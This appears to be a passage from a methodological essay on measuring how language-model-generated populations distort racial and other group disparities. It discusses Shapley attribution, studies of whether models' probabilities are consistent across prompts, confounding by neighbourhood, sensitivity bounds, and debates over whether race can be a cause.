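There is a good argument for averaging the two orders even in the small illness example, because each order gives the whole interaction to the mechanism replaced second. When the outcome mechanism is replaced first, it adds 6 points and the mediator mechanism adds 20, but only the 20 includes the interaction. The mediator mechanism adds 2 points more than the outcome mechanism when each is replaced first (8 versus 6) and when each is replaced second (20 versus 18). The Shapley values of 14 and 12 preserve this difference, whereas the mediator mechanism leads by 14 points in the outcome-first order and trails by 10 in the mediator-first order.

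However, the Shapley values of 12 and 14 points understate how much the gap would fall if the model's developer corrected only one mechanism. Correcting only the incomes would reduce the gap from 30 to 10 points, a reduction of 20. Correcting only the rule for illness would reduce it to 12 points, a reduction of 18. These two reductions add up to 38 points, more than the 26 points of excess gap, because either correction alone removes the interaction.

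Averaging over the orders can also hide a large effect. Suppose the model's rule for illness were 0.3 − 0.2w, so that people with low incomes were healthier than others. If the outcome mechanism were replaced first, the gap would go from 4 to −4 to −12 points, and the mediator step would be −8. If the mediator mechanism were replaced first, the gap would go from 4 to 12 to −12, and the mediator step would be +8. The mediator mechanism's Shapley value, the average of these two steps, would be zero, although the model's incomes are as unrealistic as before and change the gap by 8 points in either order.

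Reporting the interaction separately avoids this problem. In the original example, the analyst would report 6 points for the outcome mechanism alone, 8 for the mediator mechanism alone and 12 for their interaction. The drawback is that the set of results is longer and noisier. Three mechanisms have three separate contributions, three pairwise interactions and one interaction among all three, so the three pathways would need 21 numbers instead of nine. A simpler option is to report the range over all orders, which is 6 to 18 points for the outcome mechanism and 8 to 20 for the mediator mechanism.

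### Replacing causes before effects

A different objection is that some orders make no causal sense. Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* that when the variables have a unique causal order, the Shapley value averages over "impossible orders". Dominik Janzing also co-wrote the 2021 paper that proposed the averaging. The 2026 method replaces the mechanisms of causes before those of their effects.

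Their main example is an online retailer whose prices affect the number of units sold. Suppose the price rises from $10 to $12 and revenue from $1,000 to $1,140. Customers bought 100 units at the old price. With the same buying habits, they would have bought 90 at the new price, but their habits changed and they bought 95. The causal-order method replaces the price first, so it attributes $80 of the $140 increase to the price change and $60 to the change in habits, which added 5 units at $12 each. If the new habits add 5 units at any price, replacing them first would attribute only $50 to them, because each unit would still cost $10. The Shapley value for the change in habits would be the average, $55.

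In simulations, Zhou and colleagues found that both methods came close to the true contributions when only the price changed. When customers' habits changed too, the causal-order method was closer. But the paper uses the causal order to define the true contributions, so this result cannot show that the definition is right. The method's practical advantages are clearer, since it runs in 1.6 seconds on a laptop, about 400 times faster than the earlier approach, in a system that covers more than 130 business metrics.

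"Impossible" also seems too strong. Within each sale, the price comes before the customer's decision, but customers' habits can change before the retailer changes its prices. If mechanisms are autonomous, as the whole analysis assumes, any of them can change first.

For a language model, following the causal order would mean replacing the covariates first, then the mediators and finally the outcome, the reverse of Plečko's sequence. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues also describe a method that goes from causes to effects, as an alternative to Shapley values that requires less computation. The causal diagram therefore does not support the outcome-first order. A better justification for that order is that its stages match different kinds of request.

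The other orders can also match real uses. A researcher might have a language model generate incomes for an artificial population and then apply illness rates from a survey. In the worked example, this would raise the gap from 4 to 12 points, so the right measure of the effect of the model's incomes is 8 points. Someone else might already use the model to predict illness and be considering whether to let it fill in incomes too. That would raise the gap from 10 to 30 points, so the right measure is 20.

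## Tests of whether language models give consistent probabilities

Replacement analysis relies on autonomy, the assumption that a language model's rule for marijuana use stays the same whether the prompt supplies education and income (stage 1) or the model generates them (stage 2). If the rule changes between stages, an analyst would wrongly attribute that change to the incomes the model generated.

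Plečko's theory assumes this stability by giving the model a single outcome mechanism for all stages, but the experiments do not enforce it. Plečko doesn't list this as a limitation, and no published study appears to have tested whether it matters. The two problems described next are therefore inferences from the design of the experiments.

### When the prompt changes the outcome mechanism

A language model's answers to one prompt are always consistent with some set of probabilities. The model writes a story one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the story's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The stage 2 stories therefore have a joint distribution of income and marijuana use, which gives the rate of marijuana use at each income.

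These rates may not match those at stage 1, because the text before the answer is different. The income is in a list of known facts at stage 1, but at stage 2 it appears somewhere in the story, possibly after the sentence about marijuana.

In the earlier example of income and illness, suppose the model's incomes are exactly right, with low incomes for 40 percent of group x0 and 60 percent of group x1. When the prompt supplies the income, the model's chance of illness is 0.1 + 0.2w, as in reality. When the model generates both income and illness, the chance is 0.1 + 0.5w. The gap between the groups is then 4 points at stages 0 and 1 and 10 points at stage 2. The outcome step is zero and the mediator step is +6, so the analysis would wrongly attribute the extra 6 points to the model's accurate incomes instead of its faulty rule for illness.

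The 6 points would still correctly measure how much the gap grows when the model has to make up incomes, but it would be wrong to attribute them to the mediator mechanism. The covariate step has the same weakness, because the prompt changes again at stage 3.

### Characters with a hidden persona

In Plečko's sample story, Sophia's environmental science degree, job at an outdoor-gear shop and marijuana use fit together because they describe a recognisable type of person. If a story establishes such a persona early, the persona may influence both the income and the marijuana use that follow.

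This would violate the assumption behind Plečko's identification formula that the chance factors in the two mechanisms are independent.

Suppose a model makes every character either carefree or cautious. Carefree characters make up 40 percent of group x0 and 60 percent of group x1. Of the carefree characters, 80 percent have low incomes and 40 percent smoke marijuana. For cautious characters, the figures are 20 and 10 percent. Income does not affect smoking. The rates of marijuana use are then 22 percent in group x0 and 28 percent in group x1, and none of the 6-point gap comes through income. But low-income characters smoke more often, because more of them are carefree, so the formula would attribute 2.1 of the 6 points to the indirect effect through income.

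An unmeasured common cause in survey data produces a similar error, but a better survey would not help here because the persona exists only in the model's stories. The error affects only the split into direct and indirect effects, and the total gap at each stage is still correct because it is the difference between two rates.

A hidden persona can also exist even if the outcome mechanism doesn't change between stages. If a prompt supplies a low income, a perfectly consistent model will make the character carefree more often, because low-income characters are more often carefree in its stories. The marijuana rate at each income would then be the same at stages 1 and 2, although income itself doesn't affect marijuana use.

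### The law of total probability

For the outcome mechanism to stay the same, the model's probabilities must satisfy

P(y | x, z) = Σ over w of P(w | x, z) × P(y | x, z, w)

The law of total probability requires the rate of marijuana use when the model makes up the income to equal the average of the rates it gives when the prompt supplies the income, weighted by how often the model assigns each income. Potash (2026) tested this on seven recent models in *Latent Coherence*.

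Potash gave the models short sets of records about invented situations. In one, three sources with track records report on whether a textile plant will close. The hidden variable is whether one of them, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful or careless. In separate conversations, Potash asked for the probability that the plant will close, the probability that the Gazette is careful, and the probability of closure if the Gazette is careful and if it is careless. The correct answers satisfy the law of total probability: 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Other items involved fault diagnosis and chains of linked claims. Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts.

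The residual is the difference between a model's direct answer and the value calculated from its other answers. Potash measures it in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. A residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points when the probability is near 50 percent.

A residual can arise because answers vary with the wording of the question or because the underlying judgments conflict. To separate these causes, Potash asked some questions in three wordings and estimated how much of the residual remained across all three.

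| Model | Mean residual | Persistent part (95% interval) | Rewording noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 |
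| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 |

The persistent part can be larger than the mean residual because it is a root mean square, which gives more weight to large errors, and because it comes from a subset of the questions.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were consistent to within 2 percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same mean residual, but GLM's inconsistency was mostly noise, which averaging over several wordings would reduce, while most of Gemini's remained after averaging.

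The persistent inconsistencies varied from item to item, with little tendency to go in one direction. Such errors can change the gap between groups, whereas an error that shifted both groups' rates equally would largely cancel out. A residual of 0.37, the average for Haiku, would raise a rate of 20 percent to about 27 percent. If that happened in only one group, the gap would change by nearly 7 points, slightly more than Gemma's 6.1-point mediator step for the direct effect on marijuana use.

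Simple checks would not have revealed the problem. Every model's probabilities for the hidden variable's values added up to about 1, with a median deviation of at most 0.02. The models also handled questions about interventions well. Given a table of batteries from two production lines, they could work out how a charging method would perform if technicians used it on every battery. The only notable errors came from DeepSeek and GLM, which each once gave the rate among batteries that had received the method.

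The residuals were also close to zero on items that stated every probability and required only a short calculation. They were largest when the evidence was verbal and the question concerned several linked claims, reaching 0.80 for Haiku. A request for a story about a 24-year-old White woman, as in Plečko's prompts, supplies no probabilities, so good results on calculations are little evidence that models give consistent probabilities on such prompts.

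Longer reasoning does not seem to make models more consistent. The two most consistent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while Grok, Gemini and GLM used 4,400 to 7,200. When a model reasoned longer about one wording of a question than another, its answers were no more consistent.

### Betting against a model's forecasts

The law of total probability is one of the rules that probabilities must obey. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) jointly test all the rules that apply to a given set of events. A Dutch book is a combination of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. It exists only if the probabilities that set the odds are inconsistent.

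Andrews and Sarkar showed 15 models the past 60 daily returns of a stock and asked how likely the next return was to fall in various ranges. They asked each question in a separate conversation. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 40.00 and 38.33 percent to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67 percent to the two combined. Betting at these odds on each of the two ranges and against the combined range would guarantee a gain of about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

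This guaranteed profit also measures how inconsistent the answers are. To make them consistent, some probability must change by at least this amount, but none needs to change by more. In the example, the amount is 1.1 percentage points. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2, whereas the models' forecasts differed much less in accuracy.

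The follow-up experiments, all on GPT-OSS-120B, are more relevant to replacement analysis. Inconsistency grew when some questions linked two stocks or two days, much as a story links income with marijuana use. It also grew when the prompt named the company, added a news headline or included an irrelevant remark such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Some irrelevant remarks increased it about tenfold. Random variation was not the main cause, because 95 percent of answers were identical in all five repetitions.

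The inconsistency almost vanished when a single prompt asked for all 14 probabilities together, so the model could give consistent answers but did not do so across separate prompts. Plečko's stages differ in the same way, because the model produces income and marijuana use together at stage 2, while at stage 1 a separate prompt gives it an income.

These results come from probabilities that models state in numbers. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) instead tested the probabilities that pre-trained models assign to the next word. For example, a model that gives "alcohol" a high probability after "When driving, it is not safe to drink" should give it a low probability without the "not". The models performed poorly on tests of negation, mutual exclusivity and consistency, and larger models broke some rules more often than smaller ones.

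### Stated probabilities and sampled answers

Even a model that states consistent probabilities may write stories in which the outcomes occur at different rates. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70 percent and B with probability 30 percent. It answered A in all 200 attempts. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70 and 30 percent.

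Jang and colleagues found the same pattern when they had GPT-4o simulate survey respondents. They gave it descriptions of people, including their race, sex, age, education and income, and asked it each opinion question 50 times per person. For 57 percent of the pairs of person and question, all 50 answers were the same. The distance between the pooled answers and the real survey results was 0.46, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). When they asked the model directly for the distribution of opinion in the population, the distance fell to 0.22.

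Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, seems to worsen this failure. In all three model families that Jang and colleagues compared, the tuned version sampled less accurately than its base model. All ten of Plečko's models are instruction-tuned.

Adjusting the prompt or the sampling settings does not help much. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small Qwen model to simulate a coin that lands heads 0.5 percent of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 67.8 percent. The best method that left the model unchanged removed only 19 percent of its sampling error. Training the model reduced the probability of heads to 4.1 percent. The training rewarded an answer whenever it appeared too rarely in the model's other samples.

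Stated probabilities are not always the better guide. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models describe human behaviour more accurately than they simulate it, but models trained specifically on human behaviour tend to do the opposite. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second at simulation and last at description.

Most of these tests ask for a single word or number. A model writing a story makes many random choices before it reaches the marijuana sentence, so its answers may vary more. Jang and colleagues found some support for this. When they varied the phrasing of the questions and the order of the options, the answers became more varied and their distance from the real survey results fell by 21 percent.

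If stories vary because of the name, job and hobbies they give the character, then marijuana use varies because of this hidden persona, and a model may draw its personas from a narrow range. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), Mistral-7B-Instruct chose the name "Avery" 40 times more often than expected from US figures.

### Ignorance and stereotypes

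A step contribution can also be large because a model lacks information about the population. The benchmark that Plečko and colleagues published in November 2025 has 75 tasks on how an outcome varies with one characteristic, such as age, and 94 on how it varies with two to five. A score of 100 means the model's probabilities are statistically indistinguishable from the survey's, and zero means they are no better than giving every answer the same probability or, on the harder tasks, always predicting the more common answer.

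| How the probabilities were obtained | Best average score, one characteristic | Best average score, two to five |
|---|---|---|
| From the model's probabilities for each answer | 22 | 17 |
| By asking the model for the probability | 41 | 33 |

These scores are for models with downloadable weights. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better on a subset of the harder tasks, but still not well. Both were released in 2025, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

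Plečko and colleagues calculated that giving everybody the true population average, which requires no knowledge of how groups differ, would score 46. They note that if this score were the zero point, every model would score close to zero.

The benchmark measures errors in rates, so a model that overestimated every rate by 20 points would score badly but reproduce every gap between groups exactly. Low scores therefore do not prove that models lack information about group differences, but they make missing information a serious alternative to stereotyping as an explanation for distorted gaps.

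The direct effect of race on diabetes nearly vanished when Qwen 3.5 27B supplied the diagnosis. A lack of information about how race relates to diabetes could explain this on its own. A model without that information would give otherwise similar people of different races the same chance of diabetes, so its direct effect would be zero. Qwen's outcome step for this effect is therefore not evidence of a stereotype.

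A model that treated everyone alike would not produce a significant reversal. Gemma's stage 2 stories made minority adults 4.3 points more likely to smoke marijuana than similar White adults, so race must have influenced the stories in some way. The cause might still be an arbitrary error that disappears with a different prompt. A stereotype should persist when the wording changes and should also appear in related outcomes.

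Asking the model for each group's rate would help distinguish these explanations. If the model stated the right rates but wrote inaccurate stories, it would not lack the information. Another test is to supply the correct rates. Okanović and colleagues found that this did not reduce the average error in the total gap. Plečko and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 web access on 11 tasks where it had scored zero, and it scored zero on all of them again.

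### Feeding the model's own incomes back

An analyst can test directly whether the outcome mechanism stays the same between stages 1 and 2. The analyst puts the education and income of each character in the stage 2 stories into a stage 1 prompt as known facts, along with the character's race, age and sex, and has the model generate marijuana use again. The resulting feed-back population has the incomes the model generated at stage 2, but its marijuana use comes from a stage 1 prompt.

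The mediator step then splits into two parts:

mediator step = (feed-back − stage 1) + (stage 2 − feed-back)

The first bracket is the effect of the model's incomes, and the second is the effect of having the model write the income and the outcome together. The check would find the error in the illness example with accurate incomes.

| Population | Source of the incomes | How the model produces illness | Gap |
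|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Survey | From an income in the prompt | 4 points |
| Feed-back | Model | From an income in the prompt | 4 points |
| Stage 2 | Model | In the same story as the income | 10 points |

All 6 points come from the change of prompt and none from the model's incomes. For Gemma, the same calculation would show how much of the 6.1-point mediator step for the direct effect comes from the education and income in its stories.

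The check needs one more set of stories for each model and survey, which would increase the number of stories in Plečko's experiments by a third. With 8,192 people, a third of them in the minority group, and a marijuana rate of 20 percent, the difference between the total gaps at stage 2 and in the feed-back population would have a margin of error of up to 2.6 points. That is small enough to detect a change as large as the one in the example. The margin for the direct effect would probably be wider, because its estimate also depends on how well the groups overlap.

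In one of the closest published tests, *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) compares a model's prediction from a set of data with its prediction after it has extended the data with its own samples. The samples contain no new information, so the prediction should stay the same on average. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) defines it for a sequence of a model's own answers. The feed-back check applies the same principle to facts about a single person instead.

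In replacement analysis, the analyst should compare the three effects and the marijuana rate for each combination of race and income level, because errors at low and high incomes could cancel out and leave the average unchanged.

Mistakes by the annotator could make a consistent model look inconsistent. If the annotator misreads an income, the income in the new prompt differs from the one in the story, and marijuana use may change for that reason alone. A person could recode a sample of the stories to see how often this happens.

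The check also can't rule out a hidden persona, since a consistent model would infer the persona from the income in the prompt. An annotator could look for one by recording each character's job and hobbies. If these predict income, and also predict marijuana use among characters of the same race, age, sex and income, they are probably part of a persona. The analyst could then request the job as an additional fact and treat it as a mediator.

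### Rewording and reordering the prompt

Plečko used one prompt template per survey and stage. An analyst could instead repeat every stage with several wordings and calculate the step contributions for each. Suppose a mediator step contributed +6, +1 and +5 points under three wordings. The average is 4, but with only three wordings its 95 percent margin is about 6.6 points, so the average contribution across all possible wordings might be zero.

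Differences between groups that persist across prompts need to be distinguished from those that change with the prompt. *Malice, inequality, instability, or ignorance?* (Yang, 2025) proposes doing this for fairness scores in general by dividing the total risk of discrimination into overall error, differences between groups, differences between contexts and randomness. An irrelevant sentence like those Andrews and Sarkar used would be a useful control. If a remark about coffee changed the gap as much as the mediator step from stage 1 to stage 2 does, that step would be weak evidence about the model's incomes.

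The order of the facts may matter too. In the marijuana study, the prompt lists education first, then income, then marijuana use. If a story mentions marijuana use first, the model has to generate income based on it. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* that the probability of a text is the same whatever order you multiply the probabilities of its parts in, provided those probabilities all come from one distribution.

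Trained networks do not quite give consistent probabilities across token orders. Luo and colleagues trained 27 small GPT-2 models on neuroscience articles with the tokens in forward, backward or scrambled order. The forward models predicted the articles slightly better than the backward ones, and the difference grew with model size. The scrambled models did far worse. Because each model was trained on only one order, the experiment does not show how a single model's probabilities change when a prompt lists the same facts in a different order.

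For replacement analysis, the analyst could put marijuana use first in the list of unknown facts and compare the new stories with the originals. If the marijuana rate at each income changes, the model has no single outcome mechanism for both orders, and the size of the mediator step depends on the order of the prompt's list.

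## Causal assumptions and the choice of real-world baseline

Replacement analysis compares a language model with a survey, so any mistake about the survey carries over into the conclusions about the model. The causal diagram may be wrong, or respondents may have answered inaccurately. Whether a survey is the right baseline is also debatable.

### An unmeasured neighbourhood

The neighbourhood people grew up in may affect both their income and their marijuana use, but Plečko's marijuana study has no variable for it.

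Suppose half of each racial group grew up in a poor neighbourhood. Regardless of race or income, 34 percent of the people who did smoke marijuana, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. Among people who grew up in poor neighbourhoods, 60 percent of White people and 80 percent of minority people have low incomes. Among everyone else, the figures are 20 and 40 percent.

| | White | Minority |
|---|---|---|
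| Share with a low income | 40% | 60% |
| From a poor neighbourhood, among people with low incomes | 75% | 67% |
| From a poor neighbourhood, among everyone else | 33% | 25% |
| Marijuana use among people with low incomes | 28% | 26% |
| Marijuana use among everyone else | 18% | 16% |
| Marijuana use overall | 22% | 22% |

Neither race nor income affects marijuana use in this example, so the true direct and indirect effects are both zero. But at either income level, marijuana use is 2 points higher among White people, because they are more likely to come from a poor neighbourhood than others with the same income. An analyst who has no data on neighbourhoods would calculate a direct effect of −2 points and an indirect effect of +2. If the survey estimates contained the same errors, the true direct effect on marijuana use would be −1.8 points instead of −3.8, and the true indirect effect would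 be −1.8 instead of +0.2.

The error affects every comparison with the survey. Suppose a model represents the causes correctly and gives everybody a 22 percent chance of smoking marijuana. Its direct and indirect effects at stage 1 are correctly zero, but its outcome step would be +2 points for the direct effect and −2 for the indirect effect. A model that merely copied the survey's rates at each income would have an outcome step of zero. The mediator and covariate steps do not have this error, because both stages they compare use the model's outcome mechanism.

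Real neighbourhoods raise a further difficulty because race affects where people live. *Associations of COVID-19 Hospitalizations, ICU Admissions, and Mortality*, a study of Black and White patients in Louisiana, lists four conditions for separating direct from indirect effects. One is that the group variable must not affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome. According to the study, this condition is difficult to enforce given the long history of racialization. If race affects neighbourhood, recording neighbourhoods in a survey would not be enough to isolate the effect through income. The analyst could treat neighbourhood and income together as mediators, but the resulting indirect effect would be for the two combined.

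### What sensitivity analysis can do

An analyst who can't measure a confounder can still ask how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, answer this with two numbers. One is the largest factor by which the confounder changes the risk of the outcome among people in group x1 with the same mediator value. The other is the largest factor by which any value of the confounder is more common in group x1 than in x0, again among people with the same mediator value. If a and b are these two factors, the confounder can inflate the direct effect, expressed as a ratio of risks, by at most

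a × b / (a + b − 1)

The example concerns genetic variants that raise the risk of lung cancer, partly through smoking. The estimated direct effect was a ratio of 1.72. The two factors could explain it away only if both exceeded 1.72 and the larger exceeded 2.83.

The same calculation applies to the direct effect of race on diabetes, which was +5.7 points in the survey. Suppose 12 percent of White adults have diabetes. The direct effect would raise this to 17.7 percent, a ratio of 1.48, so both factors would have to exceed 1.48 and the larger one would have to be at least about 2.3. The second factor is only 1.33 in the neighbourhood example, so a confounder distributed like that could not explain away the direct effect, however strongly it affected diabetes.

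This result assumes that the confounder is unrelated to the group variable among people with the same covariates, which is doubtful when the confounder is neighbourhood and the group variable is race. Bounds without such assumptions exist, but Ding and VanderWeele say they are often too wide to be useful. Epidemiologists already report thresholds of this kind. *The Mediating Role of Systemic Inflammation and Moderating Role of Race/Ethnicity*, for example, calculates them for the part of a racial disparity in dementia that is mediated by inflammation.

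Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, derive bounds for all three effects in the standard fairness model, given a user-chosen limit on how much hidden factors may distort the data. These hidden factors link the protected attribute to the outcome, the mediators or the covariates. In one simulated dataset, the direct effect in an ordinary model's predictions lay between 6 and 14 points. The method builds on a sensitivity model from *Sharp Bounds for Generalized Causal Sensitivity Analysis* (2023) that excludes unmeasured common causes of the mediators and the outcome, so the method would not help with the neighbourhood example.

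Plečko reports no such ranges, but they would be easy to add to a replacement analysis. If plausible confounding put the survey's direct effect on diabetes anywhere between +2 and +9 points, the outcome step would lie between −1.8 and −8.8 points, because Qwen's direct effect at stage 1 was +0.2. The conclusion that Qwen weakens the effect would still hold. However, if the range for the survey's direct effect on marijuana use included positive values, the analysis would no longer support the conclusion that Gemma reverses that effect.

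### Moving a variable from covariate to mediator

Suppose 40 percent of group x0 and 60 percent of group x1 lack a degree, and lacking one raises the risk of illness by 20 percentage points. The gap in illness is then 4 points. Now suppose a model has the right rule for illness but exaggerates the difference in education, with 20 percent of x0 and 80 percent of x1 lacking a degree. Its gap in illness is 12 points.

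The extra 8 points appear in the mediator step of the indirect effect if the analyst treats education as a mediator, and in the covariate step of the spurious effect if the analyst treats it as a covariate. The same error is therefore attributed to a different mechanism depending on education's role. Changing the role also changes the experiment, because the stage 2 prompt supplies the covariates but leaves the mediators to the model.

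Treating socioeconomic position as either a confounder or a mediator can be defensible. According to *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities*, the choice may depend on when researchers measure it. A family's position at a child's birth may reflect earlier history and confound the effect of race, whereas an adult's income comes later and is more naturally a mediator. Surveys of adults mix the two, since a respondent's education partly reflects their parents' circumstances. The choice also has moral weight. *Causal Humility* (2026) points out that a variable may be a legitimate mediator under one causal account and a proxy for accumulated disadvantage under another.

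Grouping the mediators avoids some of these decisions but does not show which mediator matters. Berarducci and colleagues split the indirect effect by mediator in one of their analyses and found that the effect through occupation was about twice as large as the effect through weekly hours, although both were small. Such a split requires a causal order among the mediators, which is hard to choose in the diabetes study because exercise and weight affect each other.

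### Can race and sex be causes?

Estimating a direct effect of race means comparing people of different races who have the same education and income. Some critics believe this comparison misunderstands what race is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make this argument about sex, using the Berkeley admissions case. A causal diagram with an arrow from sex to department choice assumes modularity, which means that one could change how sex influences department choice without changing what sex is. They think this assumption is a conceptual error, because many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status.

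Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think it is confused to take away the social position of women and ask what effect sex has on its own, just as it would make little sense to ask how people would treat money if it couldn't buy anything. A banknote's power to buy things is part of what makes it money, rather than an effect of its being money. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also believe that discrimination is wrong because it acts on what it means to belong to a group, so analysts should describe what constitutes the group before debating what is fair to it.

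*Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) describes their later work as applying this to a prosecutor reading arrest files. Holding the place of arrest fixed might mean comparing a Black man and a White man who were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. A prosecutor would find the White man's presence there unexpected but not the Black man's, so two files that are identical apart from race would mean different things to the prosecutor.

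In *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) offer a weaker reading, in which the coefficient for race can represent how much of a racial inequality would remain if the groups had the same socioeconomic conditions early in life. This requires imagining changes to people's circumstances but, as they stress in their *Rejoinder* (2014), no intervention on race itself. They also describe a stronger reading, in which the effect of race is the joint effect of skin colour, parents' appearance, genetic background and cultural context. That reading requires all of these to be manipulable in principle, and they discuss the difficulties.

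The direct effect in replacement analysis can be read in a similarly modest way, with the +5.7 points for diabetes as the gap that would remain if minority adults had the same ages, sexes, education, incomes, weights and exercise habits as White adults. This reading still assumes that equalizing people's circumstances would change their health in line with the survey's frequencies, so unmeasured differences in neighbourhood could still bias the estimate.

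Pearl and other defenders of causal fairness argue that our inability to change someone's sex doesn't mean sex has no effects. This reply seems to miss Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's complaint, which is about what would be left to call sex after such a change. Plečko and Bareinboim defend causal fairness by appealing to the law, since plaintiffs in US discrimination cases must often show a strong causal connection between a practice and a disparity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that the direct effect is at best an incomplete account of the law, because the federal employment statute also forbids practices in which sex was one motivating factor among several.

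*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) drops the modularity assumption for social categories and uses backtracking counterfactuals, which keep every causal rule fixed and trace a different outcome back to the earlier circumstances that would have had to differ. Replacement analysis works by changing the rules, so it could not easily adopt this approach.

In reply, Leavitt accepts much of the critics' view of race but rejects the assumption that a causal effect must hold everything else equal. Who counts as Black or White depends on actual or presumed descent, which can stay fixed while neighbourhood or criminal record varies. Race therefore has a family of causal effects, ranging from one where everything else is equal to one where the associated traits vary as they do in society. Leavitt's reanalysis of a campaign experiment estimates two of these effects.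 Hispanic voters showed no detectable preference for a Hispanic candidate when other traits were equal, but showed one when those traits varied with ethnicity.

Leavitt defines these effects for a decision-maker who encounters people of different races, which fits a language model better than a survey. In Plečko's prompts, race is a word the analyst can change. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* notes that researchers regard the race stated on a job application as manipulable, even if race itself is not. Whatever race is, the word can have a causal effect on the model's answer. That effect is hard to compare with the survey's direct effect, which concerns people's own lives.

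If the critics are right, the split of the survey's gap into direct, indirect and spurious effects cannot be interpreted causally. An analyst can still report how much the total gap changes at each stage, because this does not require assuming that race is a cause or that the survey includes every confounder.

### Errors in the survey's answers

The diabetes survey records whether people have been diagnosed, and the drug survey records whether they admit to using marijuana. Both measures understate true prevalence, and if they do so by different amounts in different groups, the baseline gap is wrong.

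Suppose 20 percent of White adults and 20 percent of minority adults smoke marijuana monthly, but 95 percent of the White users admit it and only 80 percent of the minority users do. The survey would show rates of 19 and 16 percent, a 3-point gap nearly as large as the direct effect of −3.8 points that Gemma appeared to reverse. These reporting rates are invented, but Plečko's analysis would not detect a difference in reporting if there were one.

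Undiagnosed diabetes could make an accurate model look biased. Suppose 15 percent of White adults and 20 percent of minority adults have diabetes, and doctors have diagnosed 80 percent of the White cases but only 70 percent of the minority ones. The survey would count only the diagnosed cases, giving rates of 12 and 14 percent, a gap of 2 points. A model whose characters had diabetes at the true rates would show a gap of 5 points and seem to amplify the disparity. The stories and the survey also measure slightly different things. For example, a story's narrator knows whether a character smokes marijuana, but survey respondents may not disclose that they do.

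Poorly measured mediators can also distort the results. The highest income bracket in the marijuana study is "> $75,000", which puts a teacher and a surgeon in the same category. If income affects marijuana use and the White people in this bracket earn more on average, the effect of that difference is counted as a direct effect of race. Plečko's margins of error don't account for any of these problems, and a larger survey would not fix them.

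### Matching the survey is not the same as being fair

Even a perfect survey would describe a society with existing injustices, so Plečko and Bareinboim argue that fairness requires a new definition of "ground truth".

A model that exactly reproduced the survey's direct effect of sex on low pay would get a perfect score, but a company that used it to suggest salaries would pay women less. A model with no direct effect would count as dampening the real one. The company might want such a model, but it would mislead an economist who used it to simulate the labour market. Distance from the survey measures how inaccurate a model is about the United States in 2023, and whether an inaccuracy is harmful depends on what people use the model for.

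### Training data as the yardstick

Another possible baseline is the model's training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, used it to study Stable Diffusion, an early image generator whose training images and captions are public. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared the share of women in these images with the share in training images whose captions named the occupation. They counted bias as amplified when the generated images were further from an even split of women and men than the training images were.

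| Training captions | Prompts | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | Four standard prompts | 12.57 |
| Those without words for gender | Four standard prompts | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompts | Four standard prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar to the prompts and without words for gender | Four standard prompts | 4.35 |
| All that name the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |

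Most of the apparent amplification came from differences between the captions and the prompts. Caption writers often mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68 percent of the captions for female mechanics stated gender, compared with 30 percent for male mechanics. The standard prompts never mention gender, so the fair comparison is with training images whose captions don't mention it either. Those images show fewer women in male-dominated jobs.

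The final figure of 0.68 is low partly because some captions, such as "female mechanic", specify the gender to draw. For captions without such words, amplification was 2.05 points, still far below 12.57.

Seshadri and colleagues note that comparing a model with its training data and comparing it with the real world answer different questions. The first shows what the model adds to its data, and the second shows how well the data and the model together match reality. Replacement analysis uses the second comparison, so an analyst can't tell from it whether Gemma introduced a difference in marijuana use or learned it from text. Answering that would require the training text, and the developers of the ten models Plečko studied have released the weights but not the full text. The analyst would also have to find passages that resemble the prompts, since people may write about a person's race or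 income mainly when they find it notable.

### The evidence available for a task

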